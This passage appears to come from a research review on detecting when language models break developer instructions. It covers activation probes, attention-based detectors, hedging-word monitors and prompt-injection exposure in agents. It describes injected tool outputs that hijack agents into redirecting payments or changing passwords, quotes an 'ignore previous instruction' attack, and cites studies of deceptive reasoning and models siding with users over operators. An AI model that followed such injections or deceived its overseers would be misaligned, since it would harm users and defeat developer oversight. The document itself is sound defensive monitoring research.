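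Two further baselines query the model. One uses a fixed safety prompt and takes the probability of the answer "no" as its score. Ma and colleagues don't print the prompt's wording, but a request for prose is safe even when it conflicts with the developer's rule, so a question about safety would not detect the conflict. The other, known-answer detection, checks whether the model still gives a predetermined answer, such as a secret key it was told to repeat. Ma and colleagues don't include a self-check that shows the model the developer's rule and the finished reply and asks whether the reply obeys the rule. Gemma-4-31B-IT recognized non-compliant replies almost perfectly when Kariyappa and Suh asked it directly.

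The fifth baseline is *Attention Tracker* (Hung, Ko and colleagues, 2024). Its score is the share of the last prompt token's attention that goes to the original instruction, averaged over selected attention heads. A low score suggests that attention has shifted to other text. Hung and colleagues selected the heads using 30 generated sentences, with and without a simple "ignore previous instruction" attack. On two collections of prompt injections, the method reached AUROCs of 0.97 to 1.00 across five models.

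Those collections kept the instruction separate from the data, which was not supposed to contain commands. In the refund example, the model has to attend to the user's message whether it follows the developer or the user. Attention Tracker was the best alternative on Qwen2.5-14B, but on Mistral-7B it had to flag 99.59% of compliant replies to unseen conflicts to catch 95% of violations.

Attention Tracker also performs poorly on agent tasks. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kawasaki and Lee, 2026) tested it on 51 samples from AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides attacks in long tool outputs. Its average AUROC was 0.57, and selecting the attention heads on AgentDojo raised that only to 0.62. In Qwen2-1.5B, 41.7% of heads attended more to the user's instruction under attack, and Attention Tracker's selection rule discards such heads. A classifier that used all heads,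 with positive or negative weights, averaged 0.94 on AgentDojo when trained on it, but only 0.62 to 0.65 when trained on one of the other benchmarks.

Kawasaki and Lee also trained a logistic regression on last-layer activations, the same layer that ELCD uses. Its average AUROC was 0.87 to 0.99 on the dataset it was trained on and 0.58 across the others. ELCD may transfer better, because that classifier used activations from the end of the prompt rather than from a reply. The drop is still a reason to test ELCD on more than three new tasks.

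### Why precision-recall area misleads here

Ma and colleagues' other measure is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is the average precision as the threshold moves from catching no violations to catching all of them. ELCD scores 99.14 to 99.83 out of 100 on familiar conflicts. The paper's results table labels this measure "AUC", which is easy to mistake for AUROC.

A random score has an AUROC of 0.5 on any dataset. As *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* explains, the precision-recall area of a random score equals the share of positives, which is 0.5 with balanced classes and 0.09 with one positive for every ten negatives. If 90% of replies are violations, a random score has a precision-recall area of 0.90.

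The Phi-3 results look like a case of this. On familiar conflicts, the five alternatives have areas between 86 and 89, yet each flags at least 90% of compliant replies at the 95% setting. Prompt Guard's results on unseen conflicts are consistent with this too. It takes only the prompt as input, so its score for a given prompt is the same whichever model answers. Yet its area is 93.89 on Phi-3 and 14.98 on Qwen2.5-14B, because the two models differ in how many of their replies were violations, and which ones.

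The appendix gives a different picture. It describes 200 examples for each pair of rules in each direction, 100 with a conflict and 100 without. Since a violation requires a conflict, violations could make up at most half of the familiar data. ELCD's own Phi-3 results are impossible at that share. An FPR95 of 35.11% means that about 5% of violations score below 35.11% of the compliant replies. Even if all the other violations scored above every compliant reply, the area at an even split could be no more than

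$$0.95 \times 1 + 0.05 \times 0.74 = 0.987$$

where 0.74 is the highest precision possible for the last 5%. The paper reports 0.9946, which would require violations to make up about 75% of the test set. Either the test data had a different mix from the one in the appendix, or one of the figures is wrong.

Violations appear to make up an even larger share of the unseen data for Phi-3. Every FPR95 for Phi-3 is a whole percentage, which suggests only 100 compliant replies, while the alternatives' figures for Qwen2.5-14B are consistent with 739. If both models answered the same prompts, at least 86% of Phi-3's replies were violations. ELCD's area on unseen conflicts is higher for Phi-3 (97.71) than for Qwen2.5-14B (91.86), even though it flags 45% of compliant replies for Phi-3 and 10% for Qwen2.5-14B. FPR95 is the better measure because it doesn't depend on how common violations are.

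### Empty user messages

A more basic problem is that, according to the appendix, only the conflict examples include a user instruction. Ma and colleagues store the system instruction, the user's instruction and the task separately, a format they took from Shi, Wan and colleagues' *Don't Forget the Enjoin*, and they leave the user's instruction empty in normal examples. A normal prompt might contain a demand for JSON and a question about photosynthesis, while its conflicting counterpart also contains a demand for prose. The reply's activations may reveal whether that extra instruction was present, so a network could learn to detect it without checking the reply at all.

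Suppose there are 100 normal prompts and 100 conflicts, and the model breaks the developer's rule in 90 of the conflicts. A detector using that shortcut, which flags every prompt with a user instruction, catches all 90 violations. It also wrongly flags the 10 conflicts in which the model obeyed, out of 110 compliant replies, for a false-alarm rate of 9%. The rate is 3% if the model breaks the rule in 97 conflicts and 33% if it does so in 50. ELCD's results on familiar conflicts span almost exactly this range, so the published figures can't rule out that ELCD uses the shortcut, though they don't show that it does.

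The labels also encourage the shortcut. Under the paper's formula, a reply counts as a violation only if it breaks the developer's rule *and* the user gave a competing instruction, so broken JSON in reply to a prompt with no competing instruction counts as compliant. The network has to use whether the user gave such an instruction to fit these labels.

IHEval has the same asymmetry, because the user's message is plain data in its non-conflicting versions of these three tasks, while its conflicting versions put an extra instruction before the data. A detector of extra instructions would therefore transfer well, which weakens Ma and colleagues' argument that success on unseen conflicts makes template matching an unlikely explanation.

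ELCD reads a finished conversation, so researchers could test it directly by pairing replies with prompts that didn't produce them. In each case below, the developer requires JSON.

| User's instruction | Reply | Energy if ELCD checks the reply | Energy if ELCD detects the extra instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | JSON | Low | Low |
| None | Prose | High | Low |
| Plain prose | JSON | Low | High |
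| Plain prose | Prose | High | High |

The two middle rows help distinguish between the explanations. A simpler check would be to report FPR95 on only the conflict examples, which all have a user instruction. Balp-Straffon and colleagues trained their outcome probes only on conflicts, so those probes could not have relied on whether a prompt had a user instruction. New training data could also add a compatible user instruction to each normal example, which a presence probe would need.

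Other classifiers have failed because they relied on similar shortcuts. *False Sense of Security* (2025) trained three types of classifier on activations from Gemma-3-4B to recognize malicious prompts. All three reached 99% accuracy on the usual test but fell to about 23% to 30% on cleaned datasets. One of them was a small neural network, so the extra flexibility of a network like ELCD's does not prevent this failure.

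One of the eight conflict types also needs replacing, because a ten-sentence reply satisfies both of its instructions, "exactly 10 sentences" and "at least five sentences". A reply that breaks the developer's rule here may just contain a counting error. Laddha and colleagues also gave their models each side of every conflict alone, in the same layout, in 9,840 trials. This control would help separate counting errors from real violations.

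### When a script could do the monitoring

The labels come from a verifier, a set of scripted rules that test whether a reply is valid JSON, contains a forbidden word, uses the right language or keeps to a required length. Ma and colleagues checked a random sample of the labels by hand but give no error rate. They stress that when ELCD is in use, it has no access to the verifier and must rely on the activations.

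However, the developer does have access to the script, and for rules that a script can check, it is a better choice than a learned detector. A company that requires JSON can run a parser on the finished reply, at the same point when ELCD would run. On the conflict examples, the script would catch every violation with no false alarms, because its output is used as the label there. On normal prompts, it would also flag broken JSON, which the labels count as compliant but the developer would want to catch. The script also works with models whose activations the developer can't read.

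ELCD would be useful for rules that no program can check. For example, a maths tutor may give away an answer through a very generous hint, or a shop's assistant may praise a competitor without naming it. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their tests may not cover complex policies of this kind, and Balp-Straffon and colleagues leave the same question open for their probes. Both groups, like Geng and colleagues, chose rules that a program can verify because this makes thousands of consistent labels easy to produce.

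The IHEval tasks make a slightly stronger case for using hidden states. Zhang and colleagues score translations by their word overlap with a reference translation, and lists of verbs by comparison with the correct list. A monitor in real use would have neither the reference translation nor the correct list. A low score can also mean a bad translation, and Ma and colleagues don't explain how they turned such scores into violations. But a language detector could still catch many violations. For example, if the developer asks for a Spanish translation and the model replies with a solution in English, it has followed the wrong instruction.

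To find out whether ELCD is useful where scripts fail, researchers would need people to label replies to conflicts like the tutor's. They could then train ELCD on conflicts that a script can check, test it on the labeled replies, and compare it with a language model that reads the developer's rule and each reply.

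## Output length, hesitation wording and stated conflict

A developer who uses a closed model through an API usually can't read its activations and may get few or no token probabilities, but always receives the output text. The simplest signals in that text are its length and any wording that expresses doubt or mentions the conflict.

### Why a conflict has no fixed effect on length

A conflict can make an answer longer or shorter. A model given conflicting format instructions might explain the refund policy in prose and then repeat it as JSON, or add a paragraph on why it chose one format. A reasoning model might also spend several sentences weighing the two instructions. However, a maths tutor that declines to give the solution may write one sentence instead of ten, and a model that only asks which format the user prefers writes less than one that answers.

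When the developer and user ask for different lengths, a monitor can use the output length to identify which instruction the model followed, but only if it is given both instructions and their sources.

These effects can cancel out. Suppose answers average 200 tokens, and conflict lengthens half of the affected answers by 50 tokens and shortens the rest by 50. The average stays at 200, and a rule that flags long answers misses the shortened ones. Flagging both very long and very short answers would help only if ordinary answers had similar lengths, but their length depends on the question. Answering a question about opening hours takes one line, while answering one about returns from abroad may take several paragraphs.

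### What researchers have measured

No published study appears to have compared the length of answers or reasoning on matched prompts with and without a developer-user conflict. The closest is *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues, 2025; ICML 2026). The researchers started with 7,192 prompts in which the system message sets a rule that a script can check and the user message sets a task. Claude Sonnet 4 rewrote half of the user messages to conflict with the rule. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train models to reason about how the two messages relate before answering.

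The paper doesn't compare lengths, and its prompts would make a comparison hard to interpret. In one example, the system message requires at least eight highlighted sections, and the rewritten user message adds a request for a concise answer without special formatting. In another, the system message allows only "yes", "no" or "maybe", and the rewritten user message is a request for a detailed review. Requests for concision or detail change the length of an answer even when the developer has set no rule.

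Zheng and colleagues measured how often Qwen3-8B's reasoning explicitly discusses the relation between the system and user messages. They ran the model on Zhang and colleagues' IHEval benchmark and had Claude classify the reasoning.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Discusses the relation, compatible prompts | Discusses the relation, conflicting prompts | Score on conflicting prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 50.89% | 43.25% | 34.81% |
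| Told to consider the relation | 65.43% | 68.06% | 46.48% |
| Trained to consider it | 77.88% | 91.53% | 63.48% |

The untrained model discussed the relation between the messages less often when they conflicted, so a monitor that treated such discussion as a sign of conflict would do worse than guessing. On the trained model, the same monitor would catch 91.53% of conflicts but also flag 77.88% of compatible prompts, partly because the model can discuss the relation and conclude that the messages agree. Counting only the cases where the model concludes that they conflict might work better, but the paper has no figures for that.

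Discussing the relation doesn't guarantee the right outcome either. If the scores are the share of prompts the trained model handled correctly, it failed on 36.52% of the conflicts. It didn't discuss the relation in 8.47% of them, so it discussed the relation and still failed in at least 28%.

Zheng and colleagues made the trained model reason for longer by replacing the marker that ends its reasoning with the word "wait", up to two times per prompt. This made no significant difference to the model's IHEval score. A monitor based on output length could therefore register a large change when compliance has changed little or not at all.

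Laddha and colleagues plan to release all 1,887,356 scored replies, including replies to each instruction on its own and in conflict with others, so a first comparison of lengths may soon be possible without new experiments. However, the prompts with one instruction are also shorter, so a better control would pair two compatible instructions.

### Long reasoning and hesitant words have other causes

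Studies of other tasks suggest that reasoning length mostly reflects how hard a question is. Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, tested nine models on questions about what story characters believe, including what one character believes about another's beliefs. On the benchmark with the most deeply nested questions, wrong answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 clustered between 8,000 and 10,000 characters, and long wrong answers became more common as the nesting increased. OpenAI's o3 scored 0.838 on this benchmark at its lowest reasoning effort and 0.693 at its highest. On two easier benchmarks, effort made little difference.

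The cluster of long wrong answers may be partly an artifact of the output limit. Where a model allowed it, the researchers capped output at 2,048 tokens, or roughly 8,000 characters of English, so some responses may have been cut off before the answer.

A monitor based on reasoning length would fail to distinguish difficulty from conflict. It could flag a hard algebra problem that takes pages of reasoning but involves no conflicting instructions, and it could miss a conflict that the model resolves in a sentence, such as one between a request for JSON and a request for prose.

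Hesitant words in the reasoning are also a poor guide to how uncertain a model is. In *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning*, Ozaki, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 21,500 multiple-choice questions. They used regression to relate phrases in the reasoning to confidence, measured as the probability a model gave its chosen option after reasoning. "Maybe" and "perhaps" were associated with higher confidence, and phrases about checking for mistakes with lower confidence. A monitor that treated "perhaps" as a sign of uncertainty would often be wrong on these tasks.

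Ozaki and colleagues also argue that the phrases cause the confidence, but their evidence is weaker. Telling models to avoid the phrases linked to high confidence reduced the gap between confidence and accuracy in six of the seven models. Telling them to use those phrases also reduced it in five. If the phrases themselves raised confidence, the two instructions should have opposite effects.

### Models raise a conflict when asked, but often not in their answers

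In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) gave five models a system message that assigned two opposing personas, such as a buyer who wants the lowest price and a seller who wants the highest. The two personas have equal rank, so no answer can violate the instruction hierarchy. The researchers then either asked the models whether the personas were compatible or gave them an ordinary task. Another language model classified the responses.

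| What the response says about the personas | Asked directly | Ordinary task |
|---|---|---|
| They cannot both be satisfied | 33% | 7% |
| There is some tension between them | 63% | 43% |
| Nothing about a conflict | 4% | 50% |

When asked directly, the models mentioned the conflict in 96% of responses. Llama-3.1-8B had the largest gap between how often it mentioned the conflict when asked and how often it did so during a task. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was the most likely to mention the conflict during a task.

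The design probably widens the gap. Asking whether two personas are compatible suggests that they might not be, and every pair in the experiment was incompatible, so a model that reported tension between any two personas would have done just as well. The system message also told the model to respond as a single person, in the first person, which discourages comments about the prompt and may explain some of the model's failure to mention the conflict.

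Of the answers, 45% sided with one persona, 30% blended the two, 23% presented each in turn and 2% refused. One judge model rated 35% of the blended answers as leaning towards one persona, and a second rated 54% that way. Balanced wording is therefore weak evidence that a model has followed both instructions equally.

The developer's phrasing also affects how visible the conflict is. When the system message described the personas separately, more answers presented each side in turn. When it merged their traits into one description, more answers took a side. Switching between these presentations changed the mix of answer types by 28 percentage points on average, compared with 3 points for simple paraphrases. A monitor that looks for phrases such as "on the one hand" could therefore raise alarms at different rates for two developers whose instructions contain the same conflict.

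*ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared how well models detect a conflict with how often they announce it, and included prompts without a conflict. The conflicting instructions both come from the user, so they too have equal rank. For example, one prompt asks for an email of exactly five sentences and later requires at least ten. The researchers first asked models whether the prompts contained a conflict and scored the answers with F1. They then gave the prompts as ordinary requests, with and without an added instruction to look for conflicts and ask for clarification. The table shows the four models they tested both ways. The last three columns use prompts with one conflict or none.

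| Model | F1 when asked about conflicts | Announced the conflict unprompted | Asked for clarification when told to look | Conflict-free prompts wrongly queried when told to look |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.9 | 2% | 96% | 40% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83.6 | 0% | 96% | 53% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.6 | 18% | 82% | 28% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 85.0 | 4% | 84% | 22% |

The four models were almost equally good at detecting conflicts, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet announced them far more often than the others. Other models also detected conflicts well without consistently announcing them. DeepSeek-R1 had the best F1, 91.5, but usually answered without mentioning the conflict. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 87.3 and announced conflicts in 45% of cases, asking for clarification in 36% and openly choosing a side in 9%. The frontier models of late 2026 are much newer than all of these and may announce conflicts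 more or less often.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's output also stated conflicts more often when the prompt contained more of them. It did so for 32% of prompts with one or two conflicts and 64% of prompts with five or six. A customer who wants prose from a JSON-only assistant creates one conflict, so the 32% rate is the relevant one.

The F1 scores overstate how well models detect conflicts, because part of the apparent detection is a readiness to answer "yes" when asked about conflicts. A model that always answered "yes" would score 66.7 when half the prompts contain a conflict. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored exactly 88.5 on five of the nine types of conflict, the score a model would get if it caught all 100 conflicts but also reported a conflict in 26 of the 100 conflict-free prompts. Its other four scores are also consistent with 26 false alarms.

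Without the added instruction, none of the four models in the table reported a conflict in any of the 100 conflict-free prompts. Unprompted reports of a conflict are rare, but this result suggests they are fairly trustworthy.

### Counting words

Most large studies have to find such statements automatically, and keyword matching can badly misidentify them. The first version of *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) reported that a forged claim of authority was detected in 98.7% of trials, although the forged instruction was still carried out in 99.3%. The second version withdrew this interpretation because the detection flag had mostly matched negated phrases, just as a search for "conflict" would match "I see no conflict here". Two judges who independently labelled 150 repeated responses never agreed that a response had identified the claim as forged.

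Zhu and colleagues also used keyword counts to describe the reasoning of hijacked bank agents. In one model, about 6% of hijacked runs showed resistance and about 66% complied at once.

Laddha and colleagues used keyword patterns to find replies in which the model flagged a conflict or hedged about it, then checked which instruction it followed. The table compares these replies with those in which the model did neither.

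| Model family | Earlier instruction won, conflict flagged or hedged | Earlier instruction won, no mention |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 32.95% | 12.92% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 43.97% | 28.32% |
| gpt-oss | 70.59% | 62.82% |

The difference for gpt-oss could be chance. In the Qwen models, replies that mentioned the conflict were more likely to follow the earlier instruction. Developers' instructions usually come first, so a monitor that looks for hedging may be more likely to flag a reply that obeys the developer than one that disobeys. The evidence for this is indirect, because the figures also include conflicts between the user, tools and saved notes, and because the replies that mentioned the conflict came from different prompts than those that didn't.

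A model can also name a conflict and still follow the lower-ranked source. In one reply, Qwen3.5-27B listed five conflicting instructions, including the operator's policy, and then wrote that it would follow the user's instruction because it was the most immediate and explicit.

### Error rates for a rule that flags hedging

In the earlier example, 1,000 of the 100,000 requests contain a conflict and 40 end in a violation. If replies flag conflicts or hedge about them at 2.92%, the highest rate that Laddha and colleagues found, a rule that detects such replies would catch about 29 of the 1,000 conflicts. If replies that violate an instruction do this as often as other replies, the rule would catch about 1 of the 40 violations.

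The rule's false alarms come from the 99,000 requests without a conflict. For even half of its alarms to point to a real conflict, it could flag no more than 29 of those answers, or about 3 in 10,000. Many ordinary answers contain the same wording:

- An answer about a headache lists what it "may" or "might" indicate.
- A comparison of two phones uses "on the one hand" and "however".
- An answer about sale items begins with "Unfortunately" because the shop doesn't refund them.
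- A reply about a calendar mentions a "scheduling conflict".
- A request for missing information looks like a request for clarification.

The last kind can be common. In most of the experiments by Laddha and colleagues, gpt-oss took no action in 17.64% to 23.40% of its usable replies, most often because it was asking for missing content. In one such reply, it asked for a set of records and promised to apply the workflow from the repository's configuration, without mentioning that a saved note specified a different order of steps. A hedging rule might flag this reply because of the request for records rather than the conflict.

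A stricter rule could flag only explicit statements that two instructions conflict. It would ignore words such as "may" and "however", but it would still miss most conflicts because models usually don't announce them unprompted. Its false-alarm rate is uncertain because He and colleagues tested only 100 conflict-free prompts per model. Zero false alarms in 100 prompts is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%. At 3%, the rule would raise almost 3,000 false alarms among the 99,000 requests.

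Searching the reasoning as well as the answer would give both detection rules more text to use, but it can't help when the reasoning leaves out the developer's instruction, because it then has no conflict to mention. As Kariyappa and Suh added harmless chat turns to the conversation, a larger share of the failures of Gemma-4-31B-IT and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on formatting and wording rules came from reasoning that omitted or misstated the developer's instruction. A search for hedging would therefore probably miss more of these violations as conversations get longer.

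## When the outcome is settled and how much a monitor could know

A language model can answer the same prompt differently on two runs, because the software samples its tokens. A monitor that reads only the prompt, or the activations at its last token, receives the same input both times, so it can't predict both outcomes correctly. The more often identical prompts lead to different outcomes, the more serious this limit is. In *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens with agents that read planted instructions.

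### Rerunning an agent from the same point

The agents worked on AgentDojo tasks in a simulated bank, a messaging workspace, an office and a travel service. In each episode, some tool output contained an attacker's instruction, such as to redirect a payment. The researchers replayed a recorded episode up to the point where this text first entered the agent's context, and checked that the rebuilt prompt matched the original byte for byte. They call this point the exposure state. From each exposure state, they ran most agents to the end of the episode eight times without reasoning and four times with it. A run counted as following the attacker's instruction if the agent later made a harmful tool call containing the attacker's details, such as an account number.

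All runs from one state share the same text and the same activations up to that point, so they can differ only through what the agent samples afterwards. Let $p(s)$ be the chance that a run from state $s$ follows the injection, and $\bar{y}$ the average over all states. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome is $\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})$, and it splits into two parts:

$$\bar{y}(1-\bar{y}) = \text{Var}_s[p(s)] + \text{E}_s[p(s)(1-p(s))]$$

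The first part comes from differences between states, the second from disagreement among runs of the same state. The read-time share is the first part divided by the total:

$$V = \frac{\text{Var}_s[p(s)]}{\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})}$$

The table shows three imaginary agents, each tested from four states.

| Agent | $p$ in state 1 | $p$ in state 2 | $p$ in state 3 | $p$ in state 4 | $V$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
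| A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.625 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

All three agents follow half of the injections, so the total variance is 0.25 for each. For agent B, the squared distances from the average are 0.25, 0.0625, 0.0625 and 0.25. Their mean is 0.156, and dividing by 0.25 gives 0.625. A monitor that reads at the exposure state can therefore explain at most 62.5% of the variance in agent B's outcomes, and none of the variance in agent C's.

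In practice, $p$ has to be estimated from a few runs, which makes states look more different than they are. With four runs per state, agent C would appear to have a read-time share of about 0.25 by chance alone. Jia and colleagues correct for this.

### What reasoning changes

Without reasoning, 0.91 of the variance in Qwen3-8B's outcomes lay between states. With reasoning, this share fell to 0.62 (95% interval for the drop, 0.22 to 0.38), and the percentage of states whose runs had different outcomes rose from 7% to 28%. The two modes use different sampling settings, but applying the reasoning settings to the non-reasoning agent left the banking figure almost unchanged.

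| Model | Tasks | $V$ without reasoning | $V$ with reasoning | Injections followed without | Injections followed with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | All four | 0.91 | 0.62 | 42% | 32% |
| Qwen3-14B | Banking | 0.81 | 0.64 | 94% | 69% |
| Nemotron-Nano-8B | Banking | 0.53 | 0.30 | 6% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Banking, messaging | 0.52 | 0.39 | 62% | 80% |
| SmolLM3-3B | Banking, messaging | 0.25 | 0.25 | 13% | 12% |

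The differences between models are as large as the effect of reasoning. SmolLM3-3B behaves erratically with and without reasoning, so a monitor at the exposure state could never predict it well. Llama-3.1-8B, which was used for most of the outcome probes described earlier, has no reasoning mode and a read-time share of 0.74. The drops for Qwen3-14B and Gemini are less certain than for Qwen3-8B because their intervals include zero. Reasoning also made two of the models much easier to hijack, so a lower read-time share is not a sign of a safer agent.

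Some of the 0.62 only reflects which of the four settings a task came from. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B followed 67% of injections in messaging tasks and 6% in office tasks. The published rates imply that the setting alone would account for about 0.24 of the total variance. Within single settings, the share with reasoning on was 0.66 for banking, 0.47 for messaging, 0.46 for office tasks and 0.35 for travel.

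The effect of reasoning also depends on how the attack is worded. The default injection is written as a message from the user, so the agent sees two requests that both look legitimate. In banking tasks, reasoning lowered the read-time share by 0.25 under this attack, but by only 0.06, which is consistent with zero, when the injection openly told the agent to ignore its previous instructions. The agent reasoned for about as long in both cases. Jia and colleagues suggest that reasoning changes the outcome most when there is a real conflict to weigh, but they haven't tested this causally.

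### How the reasoning settles the outcome

The researchers then looked inside the reasoning. They took states with mixed outcomes, cut each run's reasoning at a fraction $f$ of its length, and had the agent continue from the cut four times. Let $q_b(f)$ be the share of continuations from run $b$ that follow the injection. The determined share is

$$D(f) = \frac{\sum_s \text{Var}_{b \in s}[q_b(f)]}{\sum_s p_s(1-p_s)}$$

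which measures how much of the variance left open at the exposure state the partial reasoning has settled. In a state with $p = 0.5$, suppose half of the runs have reached a point where 90% of continuations follow the injection and the other half a point where 10% do. The determined share is then 0.16/0.25, or 0.64.

| Reasoning written | Qwen3-8B, banking | Qwen3-8B, messaging | Qwen3-14B, banking |
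|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| 50% | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| 70% | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.66 |

Each column covers only 32 to 39 states, so the figures are rough. For Qwen3-8B in banking tasks, 0.66 of the variance was settled before reasoning began. By the first cut, 0.36 of the remaining 0.34 was also settled, which brought the total to 0.78. The total reached 0.87 by the last cut. The first part of the reasoning changes what the agent does next, so the reasoning can't be merely a justification written after the outcome was certain.

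Other experiments find that a model's reasoning does much to determine the outcome. Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, sampled 50 continuations after selected sentences in the reasoning of four models. The tasks rewarded deception, for example by asking the model to sell a car with hidden defects. Single sentences that raised the chance of a deceptive answer by more than 30 percentage points came, on average, 57% to 67% of the way through the reasoning, depending on the model. Such sentences appeared in 58% of a small Qwen model's deceptive runs but only 16% of gpt-oss-20b's, so a monitor can't count on finding one.

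In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), a probe on gpt-oss-20b identified the agent's next action 41.5% of the time before the agent reasoned and 66.5% of the time afterwards. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026), in *The Agent Knew*, studied tasks in which one fact, such as a line of policy, decides whether an action is authorized. A probe forecast a later violation with an AUROC of 0.580 just after the agent read that fact, and 0.941 after the agent had reasoned, just before the tool call. Part of the rise comes from the later test being easier, since it also includes the agent's unrelated actions. The probe scored 0.916 when it had to distinguish violations from the same action in a version of the task that permitted it. Monitors that read the text did about as well just before the tool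 call.

### Comparing runs from the same state

AUROC compares every positive case with every negative one, and most of these pairs come from different prompts. A monitor can therefore score well by ranking prompts by risk, without any information about how a particular run will end. The within-state AUROC removes this advantage by comparing runs that followed the injection only with runs that resisted it from the same starting state.

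Any signal read before the reasoning starts has the same value for both runs, so every pair is a tie. Ties count as half, so the score is exactly 0.5, even for a perfect probe.

Agent B shows how far apart the two scores can be. Suppose it runs four times from each state and follows the injection 0, 1, 3 and 4 times. That gives 8 runs of each kind and 64 pairs, of which only 6 come from the same state. A monitor that knows each state's exact $p$ and uses it as its score wins 57 pairs, ties 6 and loses 1. In the table, the two middle columns give the count for each run, and the last column adds up the points for the whole row:

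| Runs that followed the injection | Resisting runs with a lower score | Resisting runs with the same score | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 run from state 2 | 4 | 3 | 5.5 |
| 3 runs from state 3 | 7 | 1 | 22.5 |
| 4 runs from state 4 | 8 | 0 | 32 |

The total is 60 points out of 64, which gives a pooled AUROC of 0.94, but the within-state AUROC is 0.5. The same limit applies to last-prompt-token probes such as Balp-Straffon and colleagues' probe, which reached 0.97 balanced accuracy. That figure measures how well the probe separates different prompts, not how well it separates two runs of the same prompt.

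Jia and colleagues also calculate a state-mean AUROC, which replaces each run's score with the average for its state. After 30% of the reasoning in banking tasks, GPT-4o had a pooled AUROC of 0.58, a state-mean AUROC of 0.64 and a within-state AUROC close to 0.5. Its scores helped identify risky states, but the differences in score between runs from the same state only added noise.

### How close monitors came to the ceiling

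The best possible way to rank runs from one state is by the chance that each will follow the injection, given its reasoning so far. Jia and colleagues estimated this chance from the four continuations and used the resulting AUROC as a ceiling for monitors. Noise in the estimate lowers the ceiling, so a monitor can occasionally score above it. The table gives within-state AUROCs for Qwen3-8B in banking tasks.

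| Monitor | 30% of reasoning | 50% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated ceiling | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash, no reasoning | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash, with reasoning | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| GPT-5 judging simulated actions | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Probe on activations | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
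| Word-frequency classifier | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

Across the settings, the two weaker language-model monitors fell significantly below the ceiling in 15 of 15 comparisons, and the three stronger ones did so in 3 of 18. The researchers added the stronger monitors after seeing the weaker ones' results, so the comparisons with the stronger monitors are exploratory. All five monitors were told what the planted instruction was. The judge of simulated actions was not told, but it could read the tool calls from the four continuations, and it never fell significantly below the ceiling.

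One banking run shows why simulated actions help. The injection asked the agent to change the account password. Halfway through, the reasoning had mentioned neither a password nor the injected text, yet the run and all four continuations changed the password. Every monitor that read the reasoning gave a score near zero. But nearly half of the resisting runs in these mixed states discussed the injection, so a mention of it is weak evidence of the outcome.

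Contrary to Jia and colleagues' prediction, probes did not beat text classifiers during the first 20% of the reasoning. The differences ranged from −0.07 to +0.03 over five settings, and every interval included zero. The probe's lead at 30% in the table did not recur in messaging tasks or on Qwen3-14B. Before the reasoning began, probes and text classifiers trained on other tasks reached pooled AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.80, compared with ceilings of 0.83 to 0.99. These detectors therefore missed much of what the state had already settled about the outcome.

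Measuring at percentages of the final length slightly inflates every monitor's score in the table. Runs that followed the injection had longer reasoning, and final length alone scored 0.63 within states, but a monitor in use has only the number of tokens written so far. In banking tasks, all the language-model monitors scored 0.56 to 0.62 after 512 tokens, and the strong ones reached 0.81 to 0.82 only after 1,024. The median length was 1,432 tokens.

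### Detecting exposure to an injection

A probe can do very well before the reasoning starts if it is trained to detect something in the input. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, trained linear probes on eight open-weight models, from Qwen3.5-2B to the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi-K3. The probes were trained to detect whether the latest tool result contained an injection, regardless of what the agent did next. AUROC ranged from 0.934 to 0.979 on attacks, task settings and system prompts that were all absent from training. The researchers picked each model's best layer on this same test, so the figures are slightly optimistic.

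The target is exposure (whether the model read an injection) rather than compliance (whether it followed one), and exposure can be much more common. When GLM-5.2 read an injection, the attack succeeded about 4 times in 1,000. A perfect exposure alarm would go off in all 1,000 of those runs, so if it were used to predict hijacks, it would be wrong in about 996.

Dong and colleagues also trained a probe on Qwen3-8B to predict whether the attack would eventually succeed. It reached AUROCs of 0.825 to 0.891, compared with 0.976 for detecting exposure on the strictest test. Even these lower scores may partly reflect exposure, since an attack can't succeed unless the agent reads it. Probes on the base versions of two models, before chat training, detected exposure almost as well, which suggests that the signal comes largely from recognizing a kind of text.

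A language model classified Qwen3-8B's reasoning in 634 turns where the probe had correctly detected an injection. It judged that the reasoning ignored the risk in 31% of turns, recognized it without acting on it in 47%, and led to a safe action in 22%. Exposure alarms can still be useful, since the success rate of attacks on this model fell from 47.2% to 2.9% when the probe triggered a short warning at the start of the reasoning. The read-time share describes runs without intervention, so an intervention may still change an outcome that looks certain at the exposure state.

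### Labels from a single run

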